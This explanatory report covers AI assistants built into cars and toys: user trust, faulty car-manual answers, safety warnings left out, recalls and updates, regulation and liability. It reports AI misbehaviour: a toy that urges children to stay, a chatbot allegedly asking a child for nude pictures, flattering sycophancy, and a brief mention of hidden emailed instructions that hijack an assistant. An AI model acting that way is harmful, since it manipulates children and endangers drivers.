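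On this combined measure, people trusted Iris more than the nameless self-driving car by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.48), a moderate effect. They also attributed more of a humanlike mind to it (7.3 against 5.9 on a scale from 0 to 10) and blamed it less for the crash. The difference in trust was clearest in how calmly people reacted. On the questionnaire alone, it could have been due to chance (p = 0.14). People may also have reacted calmly because a pleasant voice relaxed them, rather than because they trusted the car more.

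The experiment provides little evidence of overtrust. People in both self-driving cars looked away from the simulator less than 3% of the time, so those with Iris did not pay noticeably less attention. The extra trust could have been useful if they were too wary at first. But the name, gender and voice raised trust without improving the car, and they might also raise trust in a worse car. Because all three were added together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered. General Motors paid for part of the research.

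### Trust in chatbots

Studies of chatbots suggest that a humanlike manner affects people's feeling that a machine is on their side more than their view of its competence. Drivers in the Virginia Tech simulator reported more affective (emotional) trust in the ChatGPT agent than in the scripted one (3.77 against 2.63), but they did not report more cognitive trust, which is based on judgments of reliability.

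Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, found a similar pattern outside cars. They showed 270 American Reddit users a post with an assistant beside it. The assistant had one function or three, and sometimes briefly explained its output. Neither the extra functions nor the explanation reliably made it seem more intelligent. People who found the assistant more humanlike also tended to think it cared about their interests. After the researchers controlled for how intelligent the assistant seemed, people who found it more humanlike did not reliably rate it as more able or principled. These are correlations between ratings collected at the same time, so they can't show that humanlikeness caused the trust.

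Warmth may still influence whether people act on what a chatbot tells them. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* that perceived warmth, cognitive empathy and competence all predicted trust across more than 2,000 interactions with language models. A driver who feels an assistant is looking after her may not think to check its answer.

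Passengers in a self-driving car may also mistake the assistant's voice for that of the driving system. Hardin (2026), in *The Agent Is Not Your Driver*, warns that designers often present the assistant as the car itself, although the two are separate. If passengers ask why the car braked, the assistant may have to guess from what it can observe, as another passenger would, but they are likely to take its answer as an official explanation. Hardin fears that they would feel betrayed if they learned it was a guess. He cites a 2025 review by Ban and Jeon as evidence that humanlike agents increase drivers' over-reliance on automated driving features. This is more direct evidence of overtrust than the Iris experiment offers.

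Using separate assistants for driving and entertainment may not stop people from trusting them too much. Hardin describes an experiment with voice-only agents in which this separation made no significant difference to trust. He would prefer an assistant that is honest about the information it has, and calls for research on how people react when they learn that the assistant isn't driving the car.

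### Wrong answers about the car

Overtrust is a particular risk when a driver asks about the car itself, because she often can't check the answer while driving. Many assistants try to avoid mistakes through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in the owner's manual and a language model writes an answer from them. This helps, but *DelucionQA* (2023), which presents 2,038 human ratings of ChatGPT's answers to questions about car manuals, shows that ChatGPT sometimes invented information even when it had been given relevant text.

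Some of the most detailed public evidence comes from *CarExpert* (2023), a BMW paper on the company's car-manual assistant. The paper includes a selection of bad answers from tests. In one, a person asked how to get out of the car while driving on the highway, and the assistant replied that this was possible "by pressing the button". The researchers chose these examples because they were bad, so the examples don't show how often such errors occur.

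*Automated Factual Benchmarking for In-Car Conversational Systems using Large Language Models* (Giebisch, Friedl and colleagues, 2025) examined CarExpert's mistakes more closely. CarExpert confused the car's "standby" and "idle" states, which mean different things in a BMW. When asked about the "welcome window", a greeting on the screen, it explained how to open the side windows with the key. Its most dangerous answer concerned the lane change warning light, which signals a vehicle in the driver's blind spot or approaching from behind in the next lane. CarExpert said the light warned of a vehicle crossing from the left and called for immediate braking or an evasive manoeuvre, advice that could cause a crash if a driver followed it on a motorway.

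The researchers tested whether other language models could catch such errors. On 103 questions, the best set-ups agreed with human experts about 90% of the time, which measures the checkers, not CarExpert's accuracy. None of the checking methods handled the three examples above correctly, so an automated check may miss a mistake that an experienced BMW employee would notice.

An answer can also be dangerous because of what it leaves out. If a driver asks how to turn on adaptive cruise control in heavy rain, an assistant may list the right steps without mentioning that bad weather can interfere with the sensors. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini, 2026) reports on a contest to find such omissions. Four teams wrote software that generated questions of fewer than 25 words for two assistants, one open-source and one from BMW. The organisers used manuals from two vehicles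 and ran each assistant on two OpenAI models. As a simple baseline, they had a language model write natural-sounding questions about randomly chosen warnings.

| Assistant | Model | Warnings missed, baseline questions | Warnings missed, most effective tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source | GPT-4o mini | 34–35% | 65–67% |
| Open-source | GPT-5 Chat | 30–38% | 73–88% |
| BMW | GPT-4o mini | 23–24% | 45% |
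| BMW | GPT-5 Chat | 20–21% | 37–38% |

The percentages are shares of test questions, and each range gives the figures for the two manuals. BMW's assistant did better than the open-source one but still left out the warning in at least a fifth of its answers to the baseline questions. Drivers would probably see a lower rate of omitted warnings in everyday use, because every test question targeted a warning and many real questions don't involve one. Another language model judged the answers and made some mistakes. The newer model improved BMW's assistant but made no significant difference to the open-source one.

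A missing warning is hard for a driver to notice, because the rest of the answer may be correct and she doesn't know there should have been a warning. Neither BMW study varied the assistant's persona, but a lazy or joking character like Grok's "Gork" might leave out more warnings.

### Children and talking toys

Young children probably find it harder than adults to judge how far to trust a chatbot in a teddy bear, since they may not know that a company writes its instructions or that it can be wrong. They may also grow attached to the bear, whether or not they believe its answers. Children love stuffed animals that can't talk, and a talking toy can also ask them to stay, as the Miko 3 robot sometimes did in PIRG's tests. An adult would recognise this as a programmed response, but a small child might think it unkind to leave.

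Attachment could also affect how children play. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) says that "a good toy is 90% kid and 10% toy" and argues that AI toys often break this rule. A chatbot supplies the words that a child would have to invent for an ordinary bear.

These concerns are plausible, but the toy tests can't confirm them because no children took part. Research with children has mostly looked at other questions. Heyselaar describes studies in which children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from traditional teaching, but the advantage had shrunk after three weeks. She also mentions a study in which people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and rated it less likeable and less believable each time. If children lose interest in talking toys as quickly, strong attachment may be uncommon. But affection may not fade at the same rate as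 a learning advantage, and a toy that never runs out of new replies may hold a child's interest longer.

Even a change that makes a toy safer could upset a child who is attached to it. If a company replaces the model in a talking bear after a scandal, the bear may make different jokes the next morning and refuse to play the child's favourite game. To study this, researchers would need to follow children for months and record whether they turn to the toy instead of people when upset, and how they react when the toy is taken away or its character changes.

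### Trust after an outburst

An outburst could leave a driver's trust better calibrated. Suppose an assistant insults a driver who has believed everything it told her about the car. She may now look up the next warning light in the manual. If Lee's proposal is correct, the surprise would also make her think of the assistant as a machine, and her response would then depend on her beliefs about machines. If she thinks they are tactless but accurate, she may forgive the insult and keep believing the assistant's answers.

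A driver could also lose too much trust in a car whose chatbot is rude. The rudeness is weak evidence about whether the chatbot understands warning lights, and no evidence about the brakes. But a driver who judges the whole car by its chatbot might ignore a correct warning about tyre pressure or stop using driver assistance that works well. Lee and See note that trust in managers suffers particularly when their actions contradict their stated intentions. Trust in a chatbot sold as a friendly companion may suffer in the same way.

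A steady record carries the opposite risk, because people stop watching for failures. Lee and See report that when the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They also report a 1993 experiment with automation whose reliability stayed constant. Surprisingly, participants who scored high on a complacency scale detected more of its failures than the comparison group, 53.4% against 18.7%, but even they missed nearly half. Similarly, parents whose car has been polite for three years may not know how to silence it quickly when it says something obscene to their children.

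Humanlike design may also slow the loss of trust when a system becomes less reliable, according to earlier research cited by Mao and colleagues. That helps after one harmless mistake, but not if the product has become worse. A server-side change can make it worse overnight, and the driver's trust would then be based on a model that is no longer running.

When a chatbot's persona becomes warmer and more flattering, as ChatGPT's did in April 2025, users may trust it more just as its advice gets worse, because people tend to trust warmth. Where trust is concerned, this change may be more dangerous than an obscene outburst, which attracts much more attention but at least gives users a warning.

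None of these trust experiments changed the assistant's persona partway through. The closest evidence is the earlier study in which people found a car assistant with a changing personality less dependable than one with a fixed personality. Those changes were meant to please, so the effect of a hostile outburst can only be inferred from research on other kinds of failure. Researchers could test it by having an assistant insult half of the drivers in a study and then give all of them one correct and one incorrect piece of advice about the car. If the insult made drivers' trust better calibrated, the insulted drivers would reject the bad advice more often than the others but still follow the good advice.

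## How far can a device be repaired after it is sold?

A built-in assistant is easier to correct after sale than almost any other part of a product. A car with a faulty brake hose has to go to a workshop. But if a toy bear starts using obscene language, an engineer may be able to rewrite its system prompt in minutes, and every bear will get the new instructions in its next conversation.

The device maker can rewrite the prompt on the server. It could also send an over-the-air update or ask owners to return the product, and the model supplier could cut off the maker's access to the model.

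| Remedy | Speed | Devices it reaches | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server-side change | Minutes to hours | Every connected device that uses the changed model or prompt | Model supplier or device maker, depending on what failed |
| Over-the-air update | Days to months | Devices that are online and install it | Device maker |
| Cutting off model access | Minutes | Every device on the maker's account | Model supplier |
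| Physical return | Weeks to years | Devices whose owners hear of the problem and respond | Device maker and shops |

So far, companies have mostly chosen the remedy themselves, as OpenAI did when it suspended the maker of the Kumma bear. Regulators' powers mainly concern the physical product. In the United States, NHTSA can order recalls of cars, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can order recalls of toys and appliances. Neither obviously has the power to make a model supplier rewrite a prompt, though either could press the device maker to remove the feature. Privacy regulators have come closer to ordering a chatbot shut off. In February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the chatbot gave children unsuitable replies.

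Cutting off a device's access to its model stops the good replies as well as the bad ones. A child can still play with a stuffed bear that no longer talks, but a driver who relies on the assistant for directions could lose it in the middle of a journey. Physical return is the slowest remedy, and often few owners send the device back. The Consumer Product Safety Commission reported in 2017 that consumers had returned or fixed only about 6% of the recalled products in their hands. Still, a return may be the only remedy for a fault in the device itself, such as a microphone that the owner can't switch off.

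### One fault in a million devices

An update channel that delivers repairs quickly can deliver faults just as quickly. A bad system prompt can affect every car or toy that uses it, including ones that have worked well for years, whereas a bad batch of brake hoses affects only the cars fitted with them.

Suppose a company has sold one million talking devices, and each has three conversations a day, spread evenly over day and night. Each conversation is one question and one reply. A server-side change introduces a fault that spoils 1% of replies, and the company corrects it after 16 hours. These figures are invented, though Grok's failure in July 2025 also lasted about 16 hours.

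1,000,000 devices × 3 conversations × 16/24 of a day × 1% = 20,000 bad conversations

Longer conversations would make this much worse. If each conversation had ten replies, and each reply had an independent 1% chance of being bad, about 9.6% of conversations (about 191,000 in the same 16 hours) would contain at least one bad reply.

Now suppose the fault is in software on the device, so the repair needs an over-the-air update. If 90% of the million devices install it, 100,000 remain unrepaired. With one reply per conversation, as before, those devices produce 3,000 bad conversations a day. Within a week, they produce more than all million devices did in the first 16 hours.

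| Share that installs the update | Devices left unrepaired | Bad conversations a day | Time to reach another 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100,000 | 3,000 | 7 days |
| 97% | 30,000 | 900 | 22 days |
| 99.5% | 5,000 | 150 | 133 days |

The hypothetical 90% is close to a real figure. Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 22V-235* (2023) covers a software recall of 594,894 cars that began in spring 2022. By the first report, in July, 537,886 cars (90.4%) had received the fix. The share rose to 98.4% in October and 99.5% a year later, leaving 2,915 cars without it. Toys would probably do worse, since many sit switched off for months.

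However, the unrepaired devices may hold far fewer conversations than the table assumes. A toy left in a cupboard holds none, and a device that can't install an update because it is offline can't reach a cloud model either. The maker can also combine remedies by having its server refuse to connect any device that still runs the faulty version.

Releasing a change to a few devices first reduces the damage further. If only 1% of the million devices had received the faulty prompt in the first 16 hours, it would have caused 200 bad conversations instead of 20,000. This works best for common faults. That 1% is 10,000 devices, which hold 30,000 conversations a day, so a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations would probably not show up on the first day.

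### How an update is signed, installed and undone

To send an over-the-air update, the device maker first builds and tests a file. The maker's software then calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with a secret key. The car or toy uses a matching public key to check that the file came from the maker and that nobody altered it on the way. This check doesn't cover the quality of the update, so the device will install a harmful system prompt if the signature is valid.

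The maker then usually releases the update in stages, watches for crashes and complaints, and widens the release if all goes well. Many devices keep two copies of their system software. The device installs the update on the copy that isn't running, then restarts from that copy. If the updated copy doesn't start properly, the device returns to the old one.

In countries that apply the UN's vehicle rules, car makers need safeguards for software updates. Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the car maker Stellantis, lists among the requirements that a vehicle can restore the previous version after a failed update and has enough power to complete an update. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires the maker to tell users the update's purpose, how long it will take and which functions they may lose in the meantime. If installing the update while driving would be unsafe, the maker must ensure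 that nobody can drive the car until installation has finished.

These safeguards respond to technical failures. A car whose assistant has become abusive still starts normally, so somebody has to notice the abuse and the maker has to send another update. Reinstalling the old version may not work, because many devices refuse older software to stop attackers from bringing back a known security hole. The maker may have to package the old persona as a new version and sign it again.

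A device can't undo a server-side change because it has no copy of the previous model or prompt. Only the company that made the change can undo it, and only if it kept the previous version. OpenAI had kept the earlier version of GPT-4o when it reversed an update in April 2025, and the rollback still took about a day.

### Why a persona is harder to retest than ordinary code

After changing a program, engineers run regression tests to check that everything that used to work still does. A test of a car's climate control might send the command for 20 degrees and check that the setting is 20. The test either passes or fails, and repeating it on the same software gives the same result.

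A chatbot asked for a story about a dragon can give many acceptable answers, and may give a different one each time. So a person or another AI model has to judge every reply, and Ding and colleagues found that AI judges can disagree considerably when they score a persona. Some faults also appear only after half an hour of conversation, in another language, or when a child mumbles.

Showing that failures are rare takes a very large number of tests. If a chatbot goes wrong in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is about 5% when p is 3/n, so after n conversations without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. To show with this confidence that fewer than 1 conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a maker needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure.

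Testers comparing an old version of a chatbot with a new one need roughly 23,500 conversations with each to have an 80% chance of detecting that the failure rate has doubled from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, at the usual 5% significance level.

Using software to play the user keeps the cost of these tests down. At xAI's launch price of five cents a minute, 30,000 ten-minute conversations would cost $15,000, plus the cost of judging them. Tesla could easily pay that for every major change. A firm that sells a few thousand bears might not be able to, especially if it had to repeat the tests for every language and every selectable persona. A more serious problem is that a simulated five-year-old may not talk like a real one, in which case even 30,000 conversations without a failure would be poor evidence of how the bear behaves with a real child.

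### What vehicle rules cover

In Europe, Japan and many other places, a car maker needs official approval for each type of vehicle before selling it. Two UN regulations extend this approval to software. Regulation 155 covers vehicle cybersecurity and Regulation 156 covers software updates, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from the Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority. Both also cover the company-wide systems that makers use to manage cybersecurity and updates.

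UNECE requires the maker to record each update's purpose, the functions it may affect, whether any of those functions needed official approval, and confirmation that the update passed its tests. This should help catch an update to the entertainment system that accidentally interferes with the brakes. It is much less helpful for catching problems with a persona, because the approval rules cover equipment such as brakes, steering and lights, but not conversation. A maker could probably meet the requirement without checking how its assistant talks to children.

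A server-side change may fall outside Regulation 156. The regulation defines a software update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, and xAI can replace the model behind Grok without sending the car one. On this reading, a complete change in what Grok says would not need a record, even though a small correction to the buttons on the Grok screen would.

Regulation 155 deals with attacks, so it has little bearing on a persona that drifts by itself. It could matter if someone hijacked the assistant, for example by emailing the driver hidden instructions that the assistant follows when it reads the message aloud. Officials are still revising both regulations. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists proposals from 2026 on software identification numbers, vehicles built in several stages, and which authority should issue certificates, none of which would require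 a maker to test how an assistant behaves.

In the United States, makers certify their own cars instead of using this approval system, and NHTSA investigates after sale. A maker must recall a car that breaches a federal safety standard or has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. The statute defines safety mainly in terms of accidents and death or injury in them.

### Passenger Play and Boombox

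Two Tesla entertainment features have already been test cases for these American rules. Tesla released both in software updates on about 24 December 2020, and NHTSA objected to both even though nobody had reported a crash.

Tesla's Passenger Play let people play certain games on the centre touchscreen while the car was moving. A complaint from one Model 3 owner led NHTSA to open an investigation covering 580,121 cars in December 2021, according to the agency's *ODI Resume* (2023). Tesla disabled the feature through a software update at NHTSA's request and reported a month later that 97% of the cars had the update. The *ODI Resume* dates the update to December 2022, which seems to be a misprint, since Fox Business' *Investigation into Tesla's passenger play comes to an end* puts it in late 2021 and the software's version number also begins with 2021.

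Tesla argued that the games were for passengers only. Players had to press a button to confirm that they were passengers, and the pictures on the screen hardly moved. But Tesla's data showed that in about a third of trips with Passenger Play, someone used it while the car was moving and detected nobody in the front passenger seat. NHTSA concluded that many drivers ignore on-screen notices and that makers need technical locks. The same reasoning would apply to an 18+ label on a chatbot persona, which a driver or a child can dismiss just as easily.

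NHTSA closed the case in May 2023 without deciding whether Passenger Play had been a defect, but it wrote that manufacturers recognise that distraction "can constitute a safety defect" in some instances.

Tesla's Boombox feature let owners play sounds of their choice through the speaker that warns pedestrians of a quiet electric car. The federal standard FMVSS 141 sets requirements for the warning sound and prohibits makers from altering the car's ability to produce it. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-063* (2022) shows that NHTSA began asking questions three weeks after Boombox was released and that Tesla defended the feature for about a year. Tesla then recalled 578,607 cars and used an over-the-air update to disable Boombox in Drive, Neutral and Reverse.

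That repair did not block the sounds during Summon, a feature that moves the car with nobody in the driver's seat. Tesla expanded the recall in April 2022 to cover Summon as well, according to its *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable Boombox*. The 99.5% completion rate is for this second recall, which did not require owners to make a service appointment.

Boombox is a good precedent for repairing an entertainment feature by software update, but a weak one for acting against a chatbot, because NHTSA could rely on a written standard for pedestrian warnings and no equivalent exists for what an assistant says inside the car. Passenger Play is a closer precedent because the concern there was driver distraction.

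In both cases the official process took far longer than the technical repair. A recall still has advantages over a quiet server-side correction, because the maker has to describe the fault publicly, notify owners and report how many cars it has repaired. A server-side change may leave no public trace, and a family that later sues could struggle to prove which version was running at the time.

### Could speech alone be a safety defect?

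An offensive remark does not meet the American test unless NHTSA can show that it made accidents more likely. If Grok did ask a 12-year-old in Toronto for nude pictures, the harm to him had nothing to do with a crash, so vehicle-safety law is a poor tool for dealing with it.

In principle, NHTSA could also object to a voice system that distracts drivers. In the Passenger Play case it objected to cognitive as well as visual distraction, and the statute makes no exception for sound. But the games showed pictures on the same screen that Model 3 and Model Y drivers had to check for their speed. NHTSA had published guidelines against such pictures, and it has published none for voice systems.

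The number of failures would matter too. In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a defect exists when a significant number of failures occur in normal operation, including failures from foreseeable misuse. Under that test, a persona that regularly shouted at drivers in heavy traffic might be a defect, but one outburst in several million trips would hardly qualify.

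A car maker could fairly object that drivers have listened to infuriating talk radio for decades without car radios being recalled for it. Unlike a radio presenter, though, a chatbot replies to the driver and has a personality the car maker chose. NHTSA would probably also face a free-speech challenge if it objected to the chatbot's opinions rather than to the distraction.

Tesla's cars record hard braking, so someone could check whether it becomes more frequent in the seconds after an outburst from Grok. However, Tesla says it does not link Grok conversations to vehicles, which protects drivers' privacy but makes the comparison difficult.

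Dangerous instructions would make a stronger case for a defect than insults would. In a test, BMW's CarExpert said to brake immediately when the blind-spot light came on. If an assistant often told drivers to do this, it could lead directly to a collision. A merely abusive persona would most likely be handled as Passenger Play was. The regulator asked about the feature, the company switched it off, and nobody ruled on whether it was a defect.

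### Toys and appliances under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which covers the security of connected products, is the main new law on repairs after sale for refrigerators, speakers and toys sold in Europe. It excludes vehicles that come under the EU's approval rules. Mondaq's *Exclusions and transitional scope under the EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that this exclusion applies to systems delivered inside an approved vehicle, but not to the same systems sold separately. The Act therefore does not cover Grok in a new Tesla, but it probably covers a talking gadget that a driver buys for the dashboard.

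Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, sets out the deadlines. A maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or a month after the 72-hour notice for an incident. According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), these duties also cover products sold before December 2027, including toys that children already own.

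Most persona failures probably don't have to be reported. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it without the system owner's permission, and no attacker is involved when a toy bear drifts into adult conversation. A severe incident doesn't require an attacker, but it must affect the product's ability to protect the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of important data or functions. A storytelling bear that starts to describe sexual positions seems unlikely to count as a loss of integrity in its main function, because in security law integrity usually means that nobody has improperly altered the data or the system.

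The duty to report depends more on the cause than on what the child hears. The maker of a toy bear would have 24 hours to warn the authorities if an intruder rewrote the bear's system prompt, but would probably have nothing to report if an employee wrote the same prompt by mistake. An unauthorised edit by an insider, like the one xAI described in May 2025, would be a borderline case. The maker may not know the cause within a day, but in its early warning about an incident it only has to indicate whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act.

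The Act may also not cover the model itself. It covers remote processing that the product needs to perform one of its functions, if the device maker designed the software or is responsible for it, but not cloud services developed outside the maker's responsibility. The Act would normally cover a toy company's own server, which stores the bear's prompt and filters its replies, but probably not a general-purpose model rented from OpenAI. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's July guidance, similarly notes that software that users only access remotely is usually out of scope.

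A change of model could still have legal consequences for the device maker. Under the Act, a substantial modification turns a product into a new one that the maker has to assess again. According to Orrick, a software update can qualify if it changes the product's intended purpose, significantly alters its security risks or affects compliance with the essential requirements. Replacing one storytelling model with another would probably not qualify, but an update that let a refrigerator's assistant spend money or unlock the front door might.

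From December 2027, makers will also have to handle security weaknesses for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The support period should reflect how long the product will probably stay in use, so a refrigerator may need more than five years. But the maker may also consider how long other companies support the core components, and could use a component with a short support period to argue for a shorter one overall. The duty concerns security, so a toy bear could receive every security fix for five years and still stop talking in the second year.

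### When the model or the company disappears

Even a successful device maker can't keep a rented model forever. When the supplier retires the model, the maker has to switch to another, adjust the prompt and repeat its tests, perhaps for a toy it stopped selling years ago. It may decide the toy isn't worth the expense. A maker that runs an open model on its own computers can keep it as long as it likes, but has to pay for the computers and maintain the model itself.

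A device can stop working completely if its maker closes. The California company Embodied sold Moxie, a robot companion for young children that cost about $800 and needed cloud services to talk. In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing after an investment fell through and that the robots would stop working. It gave parents a letter to help them explain this to their children. It later released software that let technically skilled owners run a replacement server at home.

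The home server kept some robots working, but it also left parents responsible for the persona. They can choose a model and write its instructions, but no company watches for failures or sends corrections. This may be an improvement for a careful parent who knows how to program, but most families would probably prefer to have a company still supporting the robot.

Humane began shipping the AI Pin, a $699 assistant worn on clothing, in April 2024. In February 2025 HP agreed to buy most of the company's assets for $116 million, and owners got ten days' notice that their pins would lose their connection. Only recent buyers could get a refund. The Cyber Resilience Act will require a maker that is closing and can no longer comply to inform authorities and users beforehand, but it does not require anyone to keep the servers running.

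Devices can also lose support when they are resold. A family that buys a used talking bear may get the previous owner's age setting and persona, while safety notices still go to the previous owner's email address. Buyers of used cars are better protected because each car's identification number is linked to its current registration, and because American law requires makers to repair safety defects free for 15 years after the first sale. But a later owner whose car assistant becomes hostile has a right to that repair only if a regulator treats the persona failure as a safety defect.

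Buyers often can't find out how long support will last. In November 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a survey of 184 connected products, from hearing aids to door locks. For 163 of them (89%), they could not find on the product's web page how long the maker would provide software updates. From December 2027, the European Union will require makers to state at least the month and year in which security support ends. For problems with how the chatbot talks, European buyers have to rely mainly on consumer-sales law, which generally makes the seller responsible for a digital service included with a product for two years, or longer if the contract promises more.

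## Who is liable when a built-in chatbot causes harm?

Repairing a faulty assistant prevents further injuries but doesn't compensate people it has already hurt. If a built-in assistant contributes to a crash, an injured passenger might sue the device maker, the model supplier, the driver or all three. No court seems to have decided such a case yet. The closest American rulings concern phone apps, while the European Union has rewritten its law on defective products to account for software.

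The passenger could base her claim on negligence or strict liability. In a negligence case, she has to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused her injury. A toy maker that never tests how its bear answers children has probably been careless. If it tested the bear thoroughly and a child was injured anyway, the family may get nothing.

Under strict liability, the family doesn't have to prove carelessness, but it still has to prove that the bear was defective and that the defect caused the injury. American courts recognise several kinds of defect. A bear with one loose eye has a manufacturing defect, because it differs from what the maker intended. If the maker attached every bear's eyes with weak thread, the whole line has a design defect. A maker can also be liable for failing to warn buyers about a risk that wasn't obvious, but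 the family then has to show that a warning would have prevented the injury.

Courts judge a design mainly by what an ordinary consumer would expect, or by whether a safer alternative would have been worth its cost. The second test makes strict liability for designs similar to negligence, because courts weigh much the same things in a negligence case. By contrast, a maker is liable for a manufacturing defect no matter how careful it was.

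When the chatbot in a teddy bear suddenly abuses a child, the defect is hard to classify. The reply departs from what the maker intended, as a loose eye would, which suggests a manufacturing defect. But every bear uses the same model, so it also looks like a design defect. The family would prefer to call it a manufacturing defect, because then they wouldn't have to propose a better chatbot. The main American cases so far have been about design and warnings.

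### Is a chatbot a product or a service?

Strict liability generally applies to products, not services, so an accountant who gives bad advice is liable only if she was careless. American courts also hesitate to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a reference book about mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable because the information in the book was not a product. But it distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, like a compass.

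An assistant in a car is close to the chart when it gives directions and closer to the book when it gives its opinion of the mayor, and it may do both within a few minutes.

A car or toy with a built-in chatbot is a product, which settles part of the question. Someone who buys a talking bear expects its speech to be safe as well as its materials. But a court still has to decide whether words can count as a defect. A cookbook publisher may be strictly liable for a finger cut on a sharp staple without being strictly liable for harm caused by a recipe. The model supplier also has an argument that the device maker lacks, because it rents out access to its computers and may never have sold the family anything.

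### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most detailed American ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, issued by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in May 2025. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to Character A.I., an app whose chatbots play fictional people, celebrities and others. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a claim, so Conway's order doesn't establish what the app did to Setzer.

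Conway treated the app as a product for claims about faults in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The alleged faults included missing age checks, no way to exclude indecent content, and characters that imitated human mannerisms. Garcia also complained about what the characters had said about sex and suicide, which is closer to ideas and expressions, but Conway reasoned that these conversations were possible only because of the alleged design faults.

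Under that reasoning, a lawyer can turn almost any complaint about a chatbot's words into a design complaint about a missing filter. A persona is especially hard to classify as design or ideas because it is both a design choice and a way of speaking. The mannerisms that Conway counted as design included the characters' habit of saying "Uhm".

For cars, an earlier case that Conway discusses may matter more. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a person hit by a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft argued that its app had distracted the driver and caused the crash. A Florida trial court held that the app was a product, because the claim concerned a defect in the app and not the ideas in it. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but a passenger could make nearly the same argument about a chatbot that distracted a driver.

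Conway also let Garcia proceed against Google as a component maker. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product and the integration created the defect. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app's model and supplied specialised computing that the app couldn't run without. Conway contrasted this with a case in which Johnson Controls had designed car seats with Saturn, which did not by itself amount to substantial participation in integrating them.

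A model supplier that produces every reply and can replace the model overnight seems closer to Google than to the seat maker. But Conway also wrote that Google would not count as a component supplier merely because Character Technologies used similar, publicly available technology, so a company that publishes an open model might not be liable for a toy maker's use of it.

Garcia's claims for negligence and failure to warn also survived, but Conway rejected her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, the case then settled before the judge or a jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death.

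Lawyers have described the ruling differently. Mondaq writes that it left open whether the chatbot is a product, while Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats the case as confirmation that courts are extending their focus on design from social media to chatbots. The order supports Chambers on the design claims, but it is one trial judge's view and doesn't bind other courts.

### The cases against OpenAI

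The next major ruling may come from San Francisco, where a court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI released it without testing how its "sycophantic design" affected users' mental health. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) lists Microsoft as a defendant too. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by 1 December there were 33 coordinated cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, and that the two sides were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product.

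OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service". People reach it over the internet, OpenAI changes it constantly, and each user gets a different answer. The families reply that they are suing over design decisions, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety. They could add that an accountant uses judgment to advise one client, whereas OpenAI gives the same system to hundreds of millions of people and nobody at the company considers each answer. If OpenAI wins on this point, that would help a toy maker less, because the toy maker sells a physical product.

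OpenAI has made the same argument in Florida, where it faces three federal suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports its position that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A car maker would find this defence harder to use when a driver turns towards a crying child, because most parents have done that, whereas a mass shooting is a deliberate crime by someone else.

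State governments can avoid much of the dispute over products and services by suing under consumer-protection law, which generally forbids misleading claims about both. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026. Their main charge, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. A company that advertises a plush cat for "safe roleplay" could face a similar suit.

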